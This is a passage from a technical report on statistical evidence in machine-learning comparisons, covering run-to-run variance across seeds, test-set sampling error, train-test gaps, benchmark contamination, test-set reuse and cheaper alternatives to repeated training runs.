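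They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds and tested them on the standard images and on versions with strong artificial corruption.

| Test images | Mean accuracy, in % | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

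The corrupted sets are copies of the standard one, so their larger spread can't be due to having fewer images. A network's score on the standard images also didn't predict its scores on the corrupted ones well. Three years before Jordan, D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the variation was larger than randomly distributed errors would produce. They found no significant excess on standard ImageNet (p = 0.20), in line with Jordan's finding, but they did find one on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

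D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in models meant for practical use. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, each with a different seed. The copies' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, even after a correction for the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712). The evidence from skin-condition models was weaker. Their accuracy among patients with the same skin type varied between seeds, but chance could explain most of this variation, except possibly in one group.

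The stability premise therefore always refers to a particular source of test questions. A recipe can be stable on photographs like those it trained on but unstable on sketches, and testing on a million more photographs would not reveal that instability.

### Evidence from language models since 2025

Language models rarely meet Jordan's favourable conditions, because they train mostly on web text and are then tested on mathematics, law or common sense. Held-out text from the training collection is the closest equivalent to the CIFAR-10 test images, and the premise has held up well there. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 111 million parameters five times at each setting, and its loss hardly varied between runs. The exception was the highest learning rate when held constant throughout training, where loss sometimes spiked and some models did not recover.

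Jordan's results also suggest that a recipe's stability depends on its learning rate. Doubling the best rate on CIFAR-10 raised the measured standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but raised the variance in true accuracy between runs about fivefold. Average accuracy started to fall at the same point. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that does not make runs differ noticeably in true accuracy. If so, carefully tuned recipes should tend to be stable, while untuned ones, which researchers often use as baselines, may not be.

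*Straight to Zero* trains models of up to 1.7 billion parameters in its main experiments, about 15 times the size of the model it trained repeatedly, and uses the same seed for every schedule. Sharing a seed probably doesn't remove the effect of chance from the comparison. In one of Jordan's experiments, multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 made two otherwise identical long runs disagree on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as two runs with different seeds did (5.19%). The case for trusting the larger runs therefore depends on whether stability carries over from small models to large ones.

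*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives some reason to think that larger models vary less from seed to seed. It measured how differently models trained from different seeds predict the next word. The predictions first became more alike during training, then drifted apart. In the larger models they slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster as model size increased, but in the smaller models it never happened. However, the only two outliers among the 50 models of van der Wal and colleagues were of the largest size they trained. Models can also make similar predictions on average even if an occasional run fails.

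Researchers usually test stability at small scale because it takes less compute. *ReScraper* calls this "common practice", and *Signal and Noise* (2025), a framework for evaluating language models, says that estimating the noise from training seeds takes too much compute for large models. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used a shortcut, continuing one 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from 90% of the way through training. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the runs could not show differences that arise in the 90% of training they shared. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) is stricter, counting each training run from one seed as a replicate and its checkpoints only as repeated measurements of that run. Some of its designs have up to three runs even at 7 billion parameters.

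The evidence from benchmarks is mixed. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports both run-to-run variation and test-set sampling error. Five pretraining runs of the baseline had standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.55 points on six benchmarks, and the new method's average gains were 1.4 to 8.1 points, at least seven times the standard deviation on each benchmark. The paper also calls the gains "statistically reliable" because they exceed the binomial standard errors, but this supports only the premise that the test sets are large enough to measure scores precisely. The claim about the recipe is convincing because of the five runs, although they cover only the baseline.

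Allen-Zhu found HellaSwag scores relatively stable across eight seeds, but scores on several other benchmarks much less so. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which tested whether training on artificial languages first helps a model learn natural ones, reports "unexpectedly high variance" across three runs of identical set-ups, in both its smallest and larger models. The Greek fine-tune shows how poorly one run can represent a recipe. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their test at ±3.4 points, less than half the range between their three seeds. They write that papers giving one number per configuration account for "the smaller of the two sources" of uncertainty.

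Some researchers try to judge stability from variation within a single run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, defends a one-seed measurement of acceptance length because it varied little between prompts and across settings. The guide rejects the same defence for a two-point gain in accuracy. That distinction seems right, but its reason for accepting the one-seed measurement is weak. A small spread between prompts shows that the average over prompts is precise. It doesn't show that another seed would give a similar result, unless there is separate reason to think that training hardly affects acceptance length.

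### The team's 0.6-point lead

B leads A by 0.6 points on the 10,000 questions, with a paired standard error of 0.24. To turn this into an error for the two recipes, the team must add the run-to-run variance of each:

$$SE_{recipes} = \sqrt{SE_{paired}^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

The paired standard error already covers part of the effect of retraining. Suppose A and B were two runs of one recipe, with equal true accuracy and independent errors. Each of the 600 questions on which they disagree would then be equally likely to favour either, and the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of √600/10,000, or 0.24 points, which is the paired standard error. So if errors are independent, the error bar from one run of each recipe applies to the recipes as well as the models, except that it omits differences in true accuracy between runs, which σ accounts for.

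The table assumes that both recipes have the same σ and that the models would disagree on 6% of questions in a larger test too.

| σ of each recipe, in points | Where the value comes from | Standard error with 10,000 questions | Standard error with 1,000,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | Jordan's ImageNet networks | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.257 | the same networks on ImageNet-Sketch | 0.44 | 0.36 |
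| 0.3 | assumed for the example | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 2.08 | BERT-large fine-tuning | 2.95 | 2.94 |

If the recipes are as stable as the ImageNet networks, the standard error hardly changes. B's lead is still 2.4 standard errors, so the team can claim that recipe B is better. With a σ of 0.3, the lead is 1.2 standard errors and the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.6 points. Two equally good recipes would show a gap at least this large more than one time in five. A test set of a million questions would reduce the standard error only to 0.42, so a lead of 0.6 points would still not be significant.

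The scores of recipe A's five invented runs on the 10,000 questions also had a standard deviation of 0.3, but part of that spread would be luck on the questions, so σ would be smaller. The lead stops being significant at the 5% level once σ exceeds about 0.13 points in both recipes. σ is well below that limit for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and probably just below it for the Llama models on HellaSwag. For BERT-base fine-tuning, σ is 0.21, which is above the limit.

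If σ is 0.3, training each recipe three times and testing on the original 10,000 questions would reduce the standard error to 0.35 or less, a larger improvement than adding 990,000 questions would give.

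## What near-identical train and test scores show

Researchers with a single run can also point to a small generalisation gap. Suppose model A correctly answers 87.2% of a sample of its training questions and 87.0% of the 10,000 test questions, a gap of 0.2 points. A model that had only memorised the answers to its training questions would do far better on those than on new ones. If the test questions were new to the model, a gap this small rules out memorised training examples as the explanation for the 87.0%.

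Uncertainty in either the training or test score makes the gap between them uncertain. For model A, test-set sampling error alone makes the gap uncertain by about 0.7 points either way.

Some gaps between train and test scores do reveal memorisation. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares networks trained to judge chess moves on datasets of different sizes. With positions from 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, learning details of the training data that did not help with new positions. With 100,000 games, they did not overfit. If every network trained for the same number of steps, it saw each example in the smaller dataset about 300 times and each example in the larger one about 30 times.

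### When the model sees each document once

Pretraining a language model usually takes one pass, or little more, through a very large collection of text, so the gap between train and test scores is almost guaranteed to be small. The training loss is already a held-out loss because the software computes it on each new batch of documents before using that batch to adjust the weights.

Write w with subscript t−1 for the weights before step t, and z with subscript t for the batch at that step. If the batches are independent draws from one source, then

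$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w_{t-1}, z_t)\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}\right] = L(w_{t-1})$$

where ℓ is the loss on the batch and L(w) is the loss that a model with weights w would have on unlimited text from the source. Averaging the training loss over many steps therefore estimates the true loss of the models at those steps.

Statisticians call this *progressive validation*. Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), analysed a procedure that sets aside m examples, tests the model on each in turn, and adds each example to the training data after its test. The m results are not independent, because each model depends on the earlier examples. But given everything that came before, each result is right on average, and this is enough for the usual guarantee to hold:

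$$\Pr\left[\hat{e} - e > \varepsilon\right] \le e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$$

Here ê is the measured error rate and e is the average true error rate of the m successive models. With 10,000 examples, the chance that ê exceeds e by more than two percentage points is at most 0.03%. Blum and colleagues also proved that ê has no more variance than an estimate from m fresh examples.

A training curve usually plots this running loss, so it can miss memorisation altogether. A model may memorise a passage when it trains on it, but the curve shows the loss from just before that training step. To find out what the finished model has memorised, researchers have to score it again on text from its training data.

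*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The team sampled some sources repeatedly (Wikipedia 3.4 times) and used less than half of the largest, a filtered web crawl. By the dataset sizes and sampling weights in the paper, about four-fifths of the training tokens were new to the model. The training curves show some gap between training and validation loss, but it grew only minimally with model size and training time. The paper concludes that most of the gap came from one set of text being harder than the other. That seems right, since overfitting should have increased in larger models and with longer training.

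The paper also drew a weaker conclusion from the gap. A bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Because the model hardly overfitted, the team expected that the effects of contamination "may not be as large as feared". But a benchmark of 10,000 questions with 100 tokens each is one part in 300,000 of GPT-3's training text, so the model could have memorized every answer without visibly changing the gap.

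The team also removed every example that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data from each benchmark, and scored the model again on the rest. This flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a significant minority of the passages seemed to be in the training data, but the effect on the score was negligible. This check is much better evidence than the gap because it tests the benchmark questions directly.

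### Equal gaps from unequal runs

A small gap between training and test scores gives no information about how well other seeds would score. Suppose one run of a recipe scores 91.2% on training data and 91.1% on the test set, and another scores 90.3% and 90.2%. Both gaps are 0.1 points, but the second model scores 0.9 points lower on both. Differences between runs often shift both scores together, and subtracting one from the other removes the shift the reader wants to know about.

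A large gap between train and test scores does not imply unstable runs either. The CIFAR-10 networks that Jordan trained for 64 epochs were stable, but they probably fitted nearly all of their training images, which would make their gap about five points.

Few papers, if any, openly offer matching train and test scores in place of repeated runs. The closest case is the chess study, which states that seeing no overfitting "justifies always using the fully trained model". This means that if the test loss never starts to rise, the last checkpoint is as good a choice as any earlier one. The study's largest dataset supports this well, because the networks went through it 2.67 times and so had some opportunity to memorise it. The quoted claim does not cover variation between seeds, but a hurried reader could take it as a general defence of training only once.

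Four rows in the same paper's tables of design choices appear to describe a single recipe, the default set-up in the appendix. Their accuracies on 1,000 chess puzzles are 82.0%, 83.0%, 83.3% and 84.0%. If the recipes were identical, retraining changed the score by up to two points in a setting where the authors saw no overfitting. The paper also concludes that dividing the predicted outcomes into more bins generally helps, up to a point. But the scores between 32 and 256 bins range from 83.0% to 84.4%, a smaller spread than among the four apparent repeats.

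*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) justifies its single runs by appealing to "common practice" and says that testing the same trends across several model sizes and settings will "partially mitigate" the lack of repeats. Common practice explains why the runs were not repeated but does not support the result. The second argument is fair, because each setting is a separate run, and a trend that appears in many of them is unlikely to come from one lucky seed. Bergsma and colleagues report their repeated runs under the heading "Run-to-run variation in results is low", but their figure caption adds a necessary limit, "at this scale".

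The clearest wording is in *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), a study of software that reads drawings of molecules. It says its intervals cover the sampling of test images and "do not measure training-seed uncertainty", because each run took between 9.5 and 37.9 hours on an H200 graphics processor. It also warns against treating differences between configurations as averages over seeds.

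A model that has learned little can also have a small gap between its training and test scores. A classifier that guesses among ten classes scores about 10% on both training and test images. The chess networks are a less extreme case. None of the three main ones, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters, overfitted, but each increase in size lowered both training and test loss. So the fact that the smallest network did not overfit does not show that it had learned all it could from the data.

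### Copies of test examples in the training data

If the training data contain copies of the test examples, memorisation raises both the training and test scores, and the gap between them shrinks.

In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how copies of test samples in training data affect programs that score image captions. Researchers train and test these programs on three collections of human ratings called Polaris, Nebula and Spica. The Spica training set contained 68.4% of the Polaris test samples, nearly always with identical ratings.

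The team then retrained one of these programs, Pearl, with and without the copies, using three seeds for each version. It measured how well Pearl's ordering of captions agreed with people's, on a scale where zero is chance. Pearl scored 61.32 on the Polaris test set with the copies and 57.61 without them. Removing training data can weaken a model for other reasons, so the team also compared groups of test samples. The copies raised agreement by 6.4 points on samples that Pearl had trained on and by 1.2 points on samples whose images it had never seen. The team estimated that 5.2 points of the gain were due to the copies, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 6.4. As a control, it removed an equal amount of similar data instead of the copies, and the gain remained.

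The advantage on the copied samples also grew with training, from 2.5 points after one epoch to 10.4 after the last, while scores on all other samples stayed within half a point. This is strong evidence of memorisation.

Copied test examples did not raise every program's score equally. Half of the Polaris test samples appear in Nebula, which DENEB trains on, but they raised its score by less than a point. Spica stores a copied caption 6.4 times on average, once for each rating, while Nebula stores it once. The learning method also made a difference, so the share of copied test examples does not by itself show how much a score is inflated. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not say that the published results are wrong, because each program's own paper tested it on sets with almost no overlap. The problem arises when researchers compare programs across collections.

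The effect of removing duplicates depends on the dataset in other fields too. The review *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, have duplicates in the training set. Removing them lowered accuracy by as much as 14% in relative terms. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined datasets of malware rendered as images. After deduplication, scores fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on four datasets with substantial overlap and did not measurably fall on two with little or none.

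*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) found exact copies of 797 ImageNet validation images in the training set. Removing these images and a few duplicates within the validation set raised the accuracy of a network trained on ImageNet by 1%. The removed images made up less than 2% of the validation set, so the network must have got most of them wrong. Conflicting labels are a likely reason, since the two images in every duplicate pair within the validation set had different labels.

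In the team's comparison, a modest number of copied test questions could account for B's lead. Suppose A and B would both score 87.0% on new questions, but B's training data contain 460 of the 10,000 test questions and B has memorised the answers. B would have got about 400 of those right anyway, so memorisation adds about 60 correct answers and raises its score to 87.6%. The copies would also make B's train-test gap look 0.6 points better.

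### Tuning on the test set

Training data without copies of test questions can still reflect the test set if the developers read the test results before choosing the data. Teke (2026) openly documents this in *ufakzeka-karar*, which describes a small Turkish model that answers questions with a fixed set of options, such as whether a message is an attack on a chatbot. Teke scored three successive versions on the benchmark HakemBench, which has 4,275 questions in seven subject areas.

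The first version reached a combined score of 0.556. It caught 205 of 217 attacks but let through only 70 of 201 harmless messages that looked like attacks. Teke read these results and added training data aimed at the errors in three areas: attacks, content moderation and customer support. The second version scored 0.645 but caught only 106 attacks, probably because the new harmless examples taught it to treat ordinary user language as safe. Teke read the results on attacks as well, then committed to a written protocol for a third version before collecting any data for it. The third version scored 0.660 and ranked seventh of 16 models.

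A search for copies would not have caught this, because Teke had already removed near-duplicates of the benchmark questions from the training data. Some new training comments still resembled the benchmark's moderation questions in style. A simple classifier trained on these comments reached 93% balanced accuracy on the benchmark's machine-written moderation questions but only 40% on texts from the web. Teke therefore warns that the later moderation scores may be too high.

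Teke marks the results in the three areas as "shaped by reading the test results" and also reports a score for the other four areas alone, on which the model gets 0.678 and ranks sixth. The three areas therefore do not seem to raise its rank, though the comparison can't show how the model would have done on them if nobody had read the test results.

Choosing settings by their test scores is an older and milder form of the same problem. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a list by John Langford, calls it "parameter tweak overfitting" and recommends keeping untouched examples for the final test. It is less clear how much harm the practice does. Liao and colleagues report that years of reusing popular test sets, including ImageNet and those of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, produced little or no overfitting, though most of this evidence comes from classification tasks.

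### A rebuilt ImageNet test set

Much of the evidence on test-set reuse comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Recht and his three co-authors built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new ImageNet set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images. Every model they tested scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

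They split the drop into three parts. With L for the error rate, S for the original test set, D for the source it came from, and primes for the new versions,

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The left bracket measures how far researchers have adapted their models to the original test set, and the middle bracket measures the difference between the two sources. The right bracket is the test-set sampling error on the new images. The paper calls this the generalisation gap, using the term more narrowly than this report does. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is unlikely to exceed one percentage point, so it can't explain the drop.

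Recht and colleagues compared models from a decade of research to separate the effect of adaptation to the test set from that of a change in the source of the images. Later models had benefited from more tuning on the same test set, so if tuning had inflated the scores, theirs should have dropped further on new images, but they dropped less. Each point gained on the original ImageNet images came with 1.1 points on the new ones, and each point gained on the original CIFAR-10 images came with 1.7. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would not detect adaptation that was equal in every model.

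| Model | Original ImageNet, accuracy in % | ImageNet-V2, accuracy in % | Rank, original | Rank, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

One explanation they offer for the lack of overfitting is that researchers could choose only among similar networks trained on one fixed set of images. That protection is weaker for language models because their developers also choose the training data. Teke's second version shows how directly test results can guide that choice.

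The drop seems to come from small differences in how people selected the images. The researchers had asked crowd workers which images matched a label, then chose new images that workers had picked about as often as those in the original set. When they instead took the images workers picked most often, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced much of the drop to the matching step. About ten workers per image give only a noisy measure, and the pool of candidate images probably contained more unclear ones than ImageNet, so a candidate's high share was more often due to chance. Using 40 workers per image, they found average shares of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new images had appeared slightly clearer in the first study. Correcting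 for this bias left 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute the drop to images that show several objects but have only one accepted label. They tested 315 models, allowed each model as many guesses per image as the image had valid labels, and found that the drop became much smaller. They cite an earlier estimate that 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones are of this kind. That difference alone could explain at most 4.4 points, so the new set's images with several objects would also have to be harder. The two explanations probably overlap, since workers may pick images with several objects less often. The images also differ slightly in date. According to *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023),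 some of the new images date from 2012 to 2014, while all the originals are older.

Comparing training scores with original test scores could not have predicted this drop, because it arose between two test sets built by nearly the same procedure. The models' ranking was much more stable than their scores, except among near-ties. PNASNet and NASNet-A both scored 72.2% on the new images, although PNASNet had led by 0.4 points on the original images, slightly less than B's lead over A.

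## Cheaper evidence when full repeats are out of reach

B's 0.6-point lead is evidence of a difference between the recipes only if scores vary little from run to run. The surest way to measure that variation is to train both recipes again. A team can calculate in advance how many runs this would take, and the number is large enough that many studies rely on cheaper evidence instead.

### How many runs a comparison needs

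Suppose the team trains each recipe k times and compares the average scores on its 10,000 questions. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/k). Bouthillier and colleagues describe the matching z-test, which treats a difference below a fixed multiple of this standard error as possible noise. With s at 0.3 points, a multiple of 1.96 and two runs of each recipe, the threshold is 0.59 points, so a measured lead of 0.6 would just pass. But the measured lead varies from one set of runs to the next, so a true lead of 0.6 would pass only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes the same extra 0.84 as in Miller's formula for the number of questions:

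$$k \ge \frac{2s^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.09 \times 7.84}{0.36} \approx 3.9$$

Here δ is the true lead. If s is known, the team needs four runs of each recipe, or eight in all. If it estimates s from the same runs, it should use a t-test, which has a higher threshold to allow for the extra uncertainty, and needs about five runs of each. The number of runs grows with the square of s/δ. With the z-test, the team would need 11 runs of each recipe if s were 0.5 points, or 16 if s were unchanged but the lead were only 0.3 points.

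The result applies to the lead on these 10,000 questions. A claim about the wider source they came from is also uncertain because the questions are a sample, and more runs can't remove that uncertainty.

The formula is only as good as the value of s, which researchers often estimate from three seeds. If scores are normally distributed, (n − 1)s² divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate:

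| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

A spread of 0.3 points estimated from three seeds is therefore compatible with a true spread of 0.16 to 1.9 points. Over that range, the formula gives 2 to 155 runs of each recipe. Three seeds can reveal a very large spread but can't establish that it is small.

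Few teams can afford eight or ten runs of an expensive model. The usual substitutes cost less, and each measures something narrower.

| Substitute | Extra training | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat only the baseline | One run per repeat | Spread of the old recipe | Spread of the new recipe |
| Repeat both recipes in one configuration | Four runs for three seeds | Spread of the lead in that configuration | Other model sizes and data |
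| Branch the last tenth of a run | A tenth of a run per branch | Effect of the last data | Starting weights and the first nine-tenths |
| Compare the recipes in many settings | None, if the study needs those runs anyway | Whether the lead recurs | Spread within any one setting |
| Test several checkpoints | None | Noise from stopping at a particular step | Everything that the checkpoints share |
| Reuse runs from a search for settings | None | Joint effect of settings and seed | Which of the two caused a difference |

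### Repeating only the baseline

A common compromise is to run the old recipe several times and the new one once, as Shan and colleagues did when they compared GenAC with its rivals. With k baseline runs and one new run, the standard error of the difference is s√(1 + 1/k), where s is the standard deviation between runs. This stays above s however many times the team repeats the baseline.

If s is 0.3 points and the budget allows six runs, five runs of A and one of B give a standard error of 0.33 points, while three of each give 0.24. To be significant in a t-test, B's lead would have to reach 0.91 points with the five-to-one split and 0.68 with the even split. A lead of 0.6 points would fall short in both cases, but by much less with the even split, which costs the same.

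The lopsided plan also assumes that the new recipe, B, varies as much from run to run as the old one, A. Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments show that this can be wrong even for recipes with almost the same average accuracy. Repeating A would also not reveal whether B's one published run was the best of several attempts.

Repeating the baseline is more useful when many new recipes are compared with it, because every comparison uses the same baseline runs. With a fixed budget, it is best to run the baseline about √m times as often as each of the m new recipes, so about three times as often if there are nine.

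### Three seeds for one configuration

Researchers who can't repeat a large grid of experiments can repeat one cell. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, from September 2026, tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, helps a language model learn from ordinary text. Its main grid covered three model sizes and four mixtures of training data, with one run per recipe in each cell. The team trained both recipes with two more seeds in a single cell, the 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture called Marin. Each run took about 1,136 GPU-hours, so the four extra runs took roughly 4,700 GPU-hours including the warm-ups. These runs accounted for less than a tenth of the text the team processed in its 3-billion-parameter experiments.

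The table gives the change that the warm-up produced with each seed.

| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten benchmarks, in points | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| HellaSwag, in points | +3.6 | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| RACE (reading comprehension), in points | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| BLiMP (grammar), in points | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Loss when repeating an earlier word list (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

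The average gain across the new seeds was nearly the same as the original gain. It could easily have been much smaller, because the team had chosen the mixture with the largest gain at this model size, and a result picked for being large is usually partly due to luck.

The changes on RACE, BLiMP and the word-list test switched sign between seeds. For RACE and BLiMP, this just means that three seeds could detect little or no effect from the warm-up. The word-list result matters more, because the paper argues that the warm-up works by improving retrieval from earlier in the text. One seed in this cell seemed to support that explanation and another contradicted it.

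The check does not measure the spread in the other cells. On another mixture, OLMo3, the warm-up's average gain at the same model size was zero, and the gain varied more than twice as much between checkpoints as on Marin. The spread between seeds on OLMo3 may therefore be larger than the 0.2 points on Marin. The average gain fell to 0.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter model, which the team trained only once per recipe. Treating that gain as real means assuming that the larger model's results vary as little between seeds as the smaller model's.

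### Branching the last tenth of a run

Repeating only the end of a training run takes much less compute than repeating all of it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* tests a method that puts each document's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the rest. The team ran every experiment once, but to gauge the noise, it finished the 1.6-billion-parameter baseline three times from the 90% mark, on separate sets of data. A full run took 1,536 GPU-hours, so the two extra branches took about 310, compared with 3,072 for two full repeats.

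The three branches averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten tasks, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The largest standard deviation on a single task was 0.9 points, on a commonsense test where the branches scored 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4. The team concluded that its experiments should have low variance.

The 0.1 is better read as a lower limit, because the branches separate only when the learning rate is low. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so it is at most about 12% of the peak throughout the last tenth of training, and the weights have little chance to move apart. Three full runs of the baseline in the pre-pretraining study had a standard deviation of 0.25 points on their average. The models and tasks differ, and three runs are too few to establish that full runs vary more, but the difference is in the expected direction.

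The paper's main result probably holds after the correction. Adding web addresses raised the average by 1.0 points. If full runs had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of 0.35, and the gain would be 2.8 standard errors. The 0.2-point gain for the 600-million-parameter model would be indistinguishable from noise.

A team could instead branch at the halfway point, which would use half a run's compute per branch and include more of the variation. It could also branch both recipes, since the 2025 check covered only the baseline.

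### The same lead in many settings

Another substitute is to compare the recipes once in each of several settings and count how often the new one scores higher. If the recipes were equally good, each comparison would be a coin toss, and the new recipe would score higher in all m settings with probability 1/2^m. The web-address method gained 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 points at four model sizes, and 1.1 and 0.8 points on two other collections of text. If the recipes were equally good, six gains out of six would happen by chance one time in 64.

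Counting wins also helps with the question the three seeds left open. In the main grid of the pre-pretraining study, the warm-up lowered the loss on the word-list test in all 12 combinations of model size and data, which would happen by chance one time in 4,096. So the retrieval effect is probably real on average, though too small to appear in every run. The warm-up raised the BLiMP score in nine of the 12, and a result at least that good would happen by chance 7% of the time.

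These probabilities are somewhat too favourable. The training runs are separate, but every model answers the same test questions, so a test that happens to suit the new recipe would favour it in every setting. The count also has to include every setting the team tried.

*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* relied on this kind of evidence. It proposes training one model on many groups of processors, called workers, that each exchange updates with one or two randomly chosen partners instead of with all the others. In all six comparisons, which used 8, 16 or 32 workers, a 134-million-parameter model trained this way had a loss 0.05 or 0.06 lower than one trained with a rival method under the same pattern of exchanges. The consistency of these gaps is also useful evidence, because they would have been much more scattered if the loss varied by 0.05 between runs.

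The method did worse when the workers formed a fixed ring. With the small model, the rival had the lower loss in all three comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.09. With a 551-million-parameter model, the method had the lower loss in both comparisons, by 0.03 and 0.05. Model size may change which method is better on a ring, or a few runs may have been unlucky. Single runs can't separate these explanations, so a trend across settings is good support for saying that a method is usually better, but poor support for a claim about any one setting.

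### Checkpoints and leftover runs

Most teams save checkpoints anyway, so scoring several of them takes only testing time. The pre-pretraining study averaged each result over six checkpoints from the second half of training and compared this with the last checkpoint alone. For the average over ten benchmarks, the two estimates of the warm-up's effect differed by 0.54 points on average and always had the same sign. On BLiMP they differed by 1.5 points and had opposite signs in six of the 12 combinations. In one case the last checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points, while the average of all six showed a loss of 0.3.

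Averaging checkpoints therefore protects against a lucky stopping point, but it doesn't measure how much another seed would change the result, because all the checkpoints of a run share its starting weights and data order. The study called a gain stable if its mean over the checkpoints was larger than its standard deviation over them. The first seed's improvement on the word-list test easily met that rule, with a mean of 0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.024, yet the second seed reversed it. The study also trained three pairs of models for longer and found an average gain at all 14 points where it tested them. Those 14 results come from three pairs of runs, so they count as about three comparisons.

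The search for good settings produces many trained models, and most teams use only the best. The rest can give a rough idea of the noise. If neighbouring settings should perform alike, the spread among their scores reflects the seed plus any real effect of the settings. The study of partner exchanges tried a grid of learning rates and momentum values for its outer training loop and found that the loss stayed stable over a broad region. This suggests that both sources of variation are small, though the test used only the smaller model.

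Experiments that vary one part of a method can also serve as near-repeats. One test of the web-address method replaced each address with a random string, so the model could still tell which documents came from the same site but learned nothing from the name. The average was 56.7, the same as with real addresses. The two runs used different text from the first step, so comparing them tests parts of training that the branching check left out. But the team did not plan them as repeats, and choosing near-repeats after seeing that their scores agree would be circular.

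### A model that uses every run

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, propose a statistical model for analysing such runs together. They distinguish *training reproducibility*, getting the same result again under the same conditions, from *inferential reproducibility*, which concerns whether a new system improves on the baseline across different settings and kinds of input.

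Their method, a *linear mixed effects model*, splits each score into parts. For a system that summarises texts, with one score per text, the simplest version is

$$Y = \beta + \beta_c I_c + b_s + \varepsilon$$

where β is the baseline's average, I with subscript c is 1 for the new system and 0 for the baseline, β with subscript c is the new system's advantage, b with subscript s is how easy or hard text s is, and ε is everything else. The analyst fits the model with and without the advantage and compares how well each version explains the scores. Because the data can include runs with many settings and seeds, a significant result applies to the method across those settings and not just to its best run. An extra term can show whether the advantage depends on a property of the text, such as its readability.

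As an example, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler retrained a published fine-tuning method for summarisation from five new seeds and the baseline from 18. The method's developers had reported the best of ten seeds. The best new model beat the best baseline by 44.41 to 44.09 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries. The p-value was below 0.0001, but the effect was small (0.10 standard deviations). This reproduces the original finding in the narrow sense, but it can't establish that the method is better across settings because it compares two selected models.

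Hagmann and colleagues also compute a *reliability coefficient*, the variance between texts divided by the total variance:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

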